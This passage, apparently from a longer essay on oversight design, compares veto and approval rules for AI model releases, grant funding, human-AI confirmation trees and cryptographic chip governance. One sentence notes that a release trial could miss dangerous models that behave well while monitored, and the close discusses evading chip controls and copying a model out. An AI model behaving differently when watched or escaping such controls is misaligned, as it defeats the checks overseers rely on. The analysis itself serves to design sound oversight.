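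A late reviewer can also be worth adding if it rarely refuses. Suppose it blocks a model only when it has specific evidence of danger, and so stops half of the dangerous models and 1 percent of the good ones. Even after three independent vetoes, it would prevent losses of 50 and cause losses of about 6. Such a reviewer would need strong investigators more than a strict standard.

The size of the loss from a dangerous release can outweigh these considerations. Measured in gains from good releases, if that loss is 1,000, the ordinary fourth reviewer prevents a loss of 800 and gives up 115. If it is only 10, the reviewer prevents a loss of 8 and still gives up 115. People who agree on how well a safety board works can therefore disagree about whether to give it a veto if they disagree about how bad a dangerous release would be.

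## Can one arrangement find good work and still stop dangerous work?

A final reviewer who refuses only on specific evidence of danger blocks few good candidates. A funding system could therefore let several people approve grants independently and let one body stop a grant only on such evidence. Christensen and Knudsen studied many structures between hierarchy and polyarchy, but in this arrangement the final reviewer also looks for a different fault than the earlier reviewers do.

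### Many funders, one hazard check

Suppose any of three funders can approve a grant, and each independently approves 80 percent of promising projects and 20 percent of harmful ones. At least one of them approves 99.2 percent of the promising projects (1 − 0.2³) and 48.8 percent of the harmful ones (1 − 0.8³). Another body then checks the approved projects only for hazards, such as results that would help someone build a weapon. If it passes 95 percent of the promising projects it reviews and 10 percent of the harmful ones, then 94.2 percent of all promising projects and 4.9 percent of all harmful ones get funded.

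If the last reviewer were a fourth ordinary funder instead of a hazard checker, 79 percent of promising projects and 9.8 percent of harmful ones would pass, and both figures are worse. That funder would reject some good projects as dull or unlikely to work, even though the other funders had already considered those questions. A hazard checker can ignore them, but needs evidence or skills that the funders lack. If errors follow a bell curve, an ordinary funder who lowered the bar until 95 percent of promising projects passed would also pass 48 percent of harmful ones.

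A hazard check does nothing about proposals that are weak but harmless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are promising, 890 are weak and 10 are harmful. As before, a promising grant gains 30, a weak one loses 1 and a harmful one loses 500. Funders approve 20 percent of weak proposals, and the hazard check passes 95 percent of them.

| Arrangement of four reviewers | Promising funded | Weak funded | Harmful funded | Value per proposal |
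|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may approve | 99.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% | −0.48 |
| All four must approve | 41.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.22 |
| Any one of three, then a hazard check | 94.2% | 46.4% | 4.9% | 2.17 |
| Three of four must approve | 81.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.30 |
| Two of three, then a hazard check | 85.1% | 9.9% | 1.0% | 2.41 |

Letting any one of three independent funders approve a grant, subject to a hazard check, beats both pure forms. A committee that needs three votes out of four does slightly better because it also turns away most weak proposals. The three-funder arrangement does better than that committee if a promising grant gains more than about 40, and better than the arrangement in the last row if it gains more than about 57. The case for using three funders therefore depends on how large the gain from the best projects is compared with the cost of a wasted grant.

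Suppose three funders review 1,000 proposals in turn, each reading only those that earlier funders rejected. They need about 2,320 readings and pass 538 projects on to the hazard check. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggested that a central team should screen out bad projects first. If errors are independent, the order doesn't change which projects get money. But checking first would require 1,000 hazard checks instead of 538 and save the funders only about 137 readings.

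The hazard check also delays grants. Manifund expected most of its regrants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation, because one person controls each budget. A two-week check could double that time.

### Who may block a grant

The Future Fund, which ran a regranting program until FTX collapsed, had a similar two-stage design. Its staff screened regrantors' choices mainly for downside risks, effects on the community and conflicts of interest. Manifund says it will strongly defer to its regrantors, but it reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason, which is more power than a hazard checker needs.

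The other grantmakers, rather than a central body, could hold the power to block projects. Another commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* described funders who would agree not to support projects when there was a consensus that they could cause harm, but would otherwise follow their own worldviews. A more flexible rule would stop a project if a set number of grantmakers objected.

Suppose one of ten regrantors wants to fund a project and the other nine review it. The reviewers are busy and aren't specialists, so each objects to only half of the harmful projects and also to 5 percent of the good ones.

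| Objections needed to block | Good projects that survive | Harmful projects that survive |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 0.2% |
| Three | 99.2% | 9.0% |
| Five | nearly 100% | 50% |

Requiring three objections to block a project works at least as well as relying on the specialist in the earlier example, even though each regrantor is much worse at spotting danger. But all nine regrantors have to read every project, and one who doesn't is counted as not objecting. If only four of them read each project, 69 percent of harmful projects get through.

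The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a larger parallel stage. In February 2025, *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* listed about 40 people who could make fast grants from their own budgets, which totaled roughly $20 million. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps arrange the fund's grants, can decline to handle a grant. In 2026 the company invited outside organizations to advise on contested cases. Nine joined, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, and the company asked members to review 30 to 35 proposed grants.

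These organizations can give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but the company makes the decision. Its early messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). If each of the nine had held a veto, the panel would have worked like the arrangement in the top row of the table. As advisers, they can warn the company of a danger, but no single one can block a good grant.

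A block right works only if grantmakers distinguish "harmful" from "not worth the money". In *Select examples of adverse selection*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund describes anonymized applications the fund rejected, many of which other donors later funded. Some involved possible harm, such as work that looked like ordinary research into making AI more capable. But the fund rejected projects mainly because the expected results didn't justify the cost. If every such rejection counted as an objection, the block right would become another quality review.

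The examples also show why the people with a block right need to talk to one another. In one case, another funder privately reported serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Some donors had funded projects that the Long-Term Future Fund had already rejected, because they assumed it was about to fund them. Caution was also sometimes wrong. The grantmaker was still looking into minor concerns about one applicant when another funder paid for the project, and none of the concerns seems to have come true.

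A commenter replied that funders should worry less about bad grants and more about missing a rare success. In the commenter's example, out of 100 projects, one is worth 1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of them yields 600, which could easily beat trying to pick the best ten. Adding the hazard check from the earlier example raises the total to 910, because the check rarely stops the one success. If two projects are worth 1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, the check turns a loss of 1,000 into a gain of 1,600. One can therefore agree with the commenter about choosing for quality and still want a hazard check.

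### Calling another reviewer only after a disagreement

A two-of-three committee doesn't need its third member when the first two agree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) saves more human effort by making one of the first two reviewers an AI model. A person and the model judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person therefore supports every final decision.

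Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the model is right. If their errors are independent,

```
accuracy       = h × m  +  h² × (1 − m)  +  h × m × (1 − h)
human reviews  = 2 − [ h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m) ]
```

If h and m are both 0.8, the tree is right 89.6 percent of the time, the same as a majority vote of three people. It needs 1.32 human reviews per case on average, while the majority vote needs 2.32 even if the third person votes only to break ties.

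Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets with known answers. Two contained 100 skin images each, one judged by 157 dermatologists and the other by 145. The others covered deepfake videos, predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and two sets of geopolitical forecasts. The researchers simulated the tree by combining people's recorded answers with a model's.

The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 percentage points (rearrests) to 10.4 points (one of the skin-image sets). It also used 28 to 44 percent fewer human reviews. But the model alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. Since adding people made the results less accurate on these tasks, the argument for including them rests on accountability and the risk of unexpected failures.

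In the earlier research example, a model as accurate as the best one in the *TASTE* benchmark did more harm than good when it discarded proposals before a person read them. In a confirmation tree, the same model would raise the value per proposal from a single reviewer's 2.22 to 2.31, because it could only trigger a second human reading and couldn't reject anything alone. The tree would need 1.46 human readings per proposal. Two human funders in parallel would raise the value further, to 2.56, but would need 1.74 readings.

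The model's cut-off also sets how strict the tree is. If the model approves every proposal, one person's approval is enough, as in a two-person polyarchy. If it rejects every proposal, both people must approve, as in a hierarchy. The evenly balanced version would be too lax for the earlier release example, where a two-of-three rule did worse than a ban.

The review ends when the first person and the model agree, so nobody catches a mistake they share. If they always give the same verdict in 30 percent of cases and judge independently in the rest, the error rate in the 0.8 example rises from 10.4 to 13.3 percent. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely related to one another's than to the model's, which favors the tree over an all-human panel.

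### Approval by several states

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies voting rules to AI chips. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. For instance, the processor might block the training of a very large model that had not passed certain safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only if the approvers, probably major states or blocs, had signed them cryptographically.

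In the basic version, every approver must sign. This gives each one a veto over new restrictions, so the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Suppose five approvers each support 80 percent of the restrictions that are needed and 20 percent of those that aren't needed. All five would sign only 33 percent of the needed ones. If four signatures were enough, 74 percent would pass, along with 0.7 percent of the unneeded ones.

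Such a k-of-n rule could also give states different numbers of votes. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) For example, if a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, because the others could otherwise slow down the chips that one state mainly uses, or force a leading state to share its technology. Smaller states might share one veto as a bloc.

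If the approvers can't agree on new rules, the old ones eventually expire, perhaps after three months. The chips would then lock down or fall back on a baseline that allows only limited uses, such as small computations. A single state could exploit this by refusing to sign until it got what it wanted, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the current rules. Changing a rule would still require every signature, and computations within the baseline would need no new signature.

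Each threshold has a weakness. With three blocs, two could use their majority to coerce the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. The baseline would be hard to build into early chips. Some people might want the whole system to stop unless all consent, since advanced AI could affect everyone.

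### Releasing a model in steps

The number of approvals required can also depend on how easily a company can reverse each step of a release. A company could first offer a model on its own servers to a few closely monitored customers, then to everyone, and only later publish the weights. It can end either of the first two steps by shutting off access, but it can't recall published weights. A small trial might therefore need one approval, general access two, and publication of the weights the most.

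In the earlier release example, requiring three independent approvals releases 51 percent of good models and 0.8 percent of dangerous ones. Suppose instead that one approval is enough to start a trial, which detects 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. Models that pass the trial then need a second reviewer's approval for general access. This arrangement releases 61 percent of good models and the same 0.8 percent of dangerous ones, because the trial stops as many dangerous models as a third reviewer would but rejects fewer good ones.

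But 20 percent of dangerous models now enter the trial. The staged version is better only if a dangerous model does less than about 4 percent of its full harm during the trial. The trial must also expose enough of the dangerous models. If it exposed only 20 percent of them, requiring three approvals in advance would be better even if the trial did no harm. A trial could miss models that behave well while monitored, or whose danger appears only once millions of people are using them.

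General access must also wait for the second reviewer's approval. If access were granted automatically unless someone objected, the scheme would have the weaknesses of default release.

### Where mixed designs fail

The hazard check in the funding example loses much of its value if the checker makes the same errors as the funders. If the checker simply accepts the approving funder's account in 30 percent of cases, the share of harmful projects that get money rises from 4.9 to 18 percent. The checker should therefore look for hazards before reading the funder's conclusion.

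A hazard check can also become a second quality review. Survival and Flourishing Corp says it is most likely to decline a grant when it thinks the downside risks outweigh the benefits. This test is reasonable, but applying it requires judging how good the project is. If the hazard checker in the funding example also applied an ordinary funder's standards, the share of promising projects funded would fall from 94 to 75 percent. With the values used there, the average value per proposal would fall only slightly, from 2.17 to 2.13, because the checker would also reject weak projects. But if each promising grant produced a gain of 100, the average would fall from 8.77 to 7.41. Requiring the checker to name a specific harm in every refusal would make it easier to notice when the check is becoming a quality review.

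Finally, people can evade the scheme by getting money elsewhere. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* pointed out that people with potentially harmful projects can often do this, especially in a fashionable field like AI. If one outside donor independently funds 20 percent of harmful projects, the share that get money rises from 4.9 to 24 percent. The commenter proposed telling rejected applicants plainly that their project might do harm, and offering them a call with a specialist who could dissuade them or help them reduce the risk.

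States could similarly evade the chip rules by making or stockpiling chips without the special processor, or by tampering with those that have it. Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting a random one in 1,000 finished devices. Inspectors would then have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but if only one device were compromised, they would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Training a large model in secret would take many compromised devices, but one might be enough to copy an existing model out of the system.
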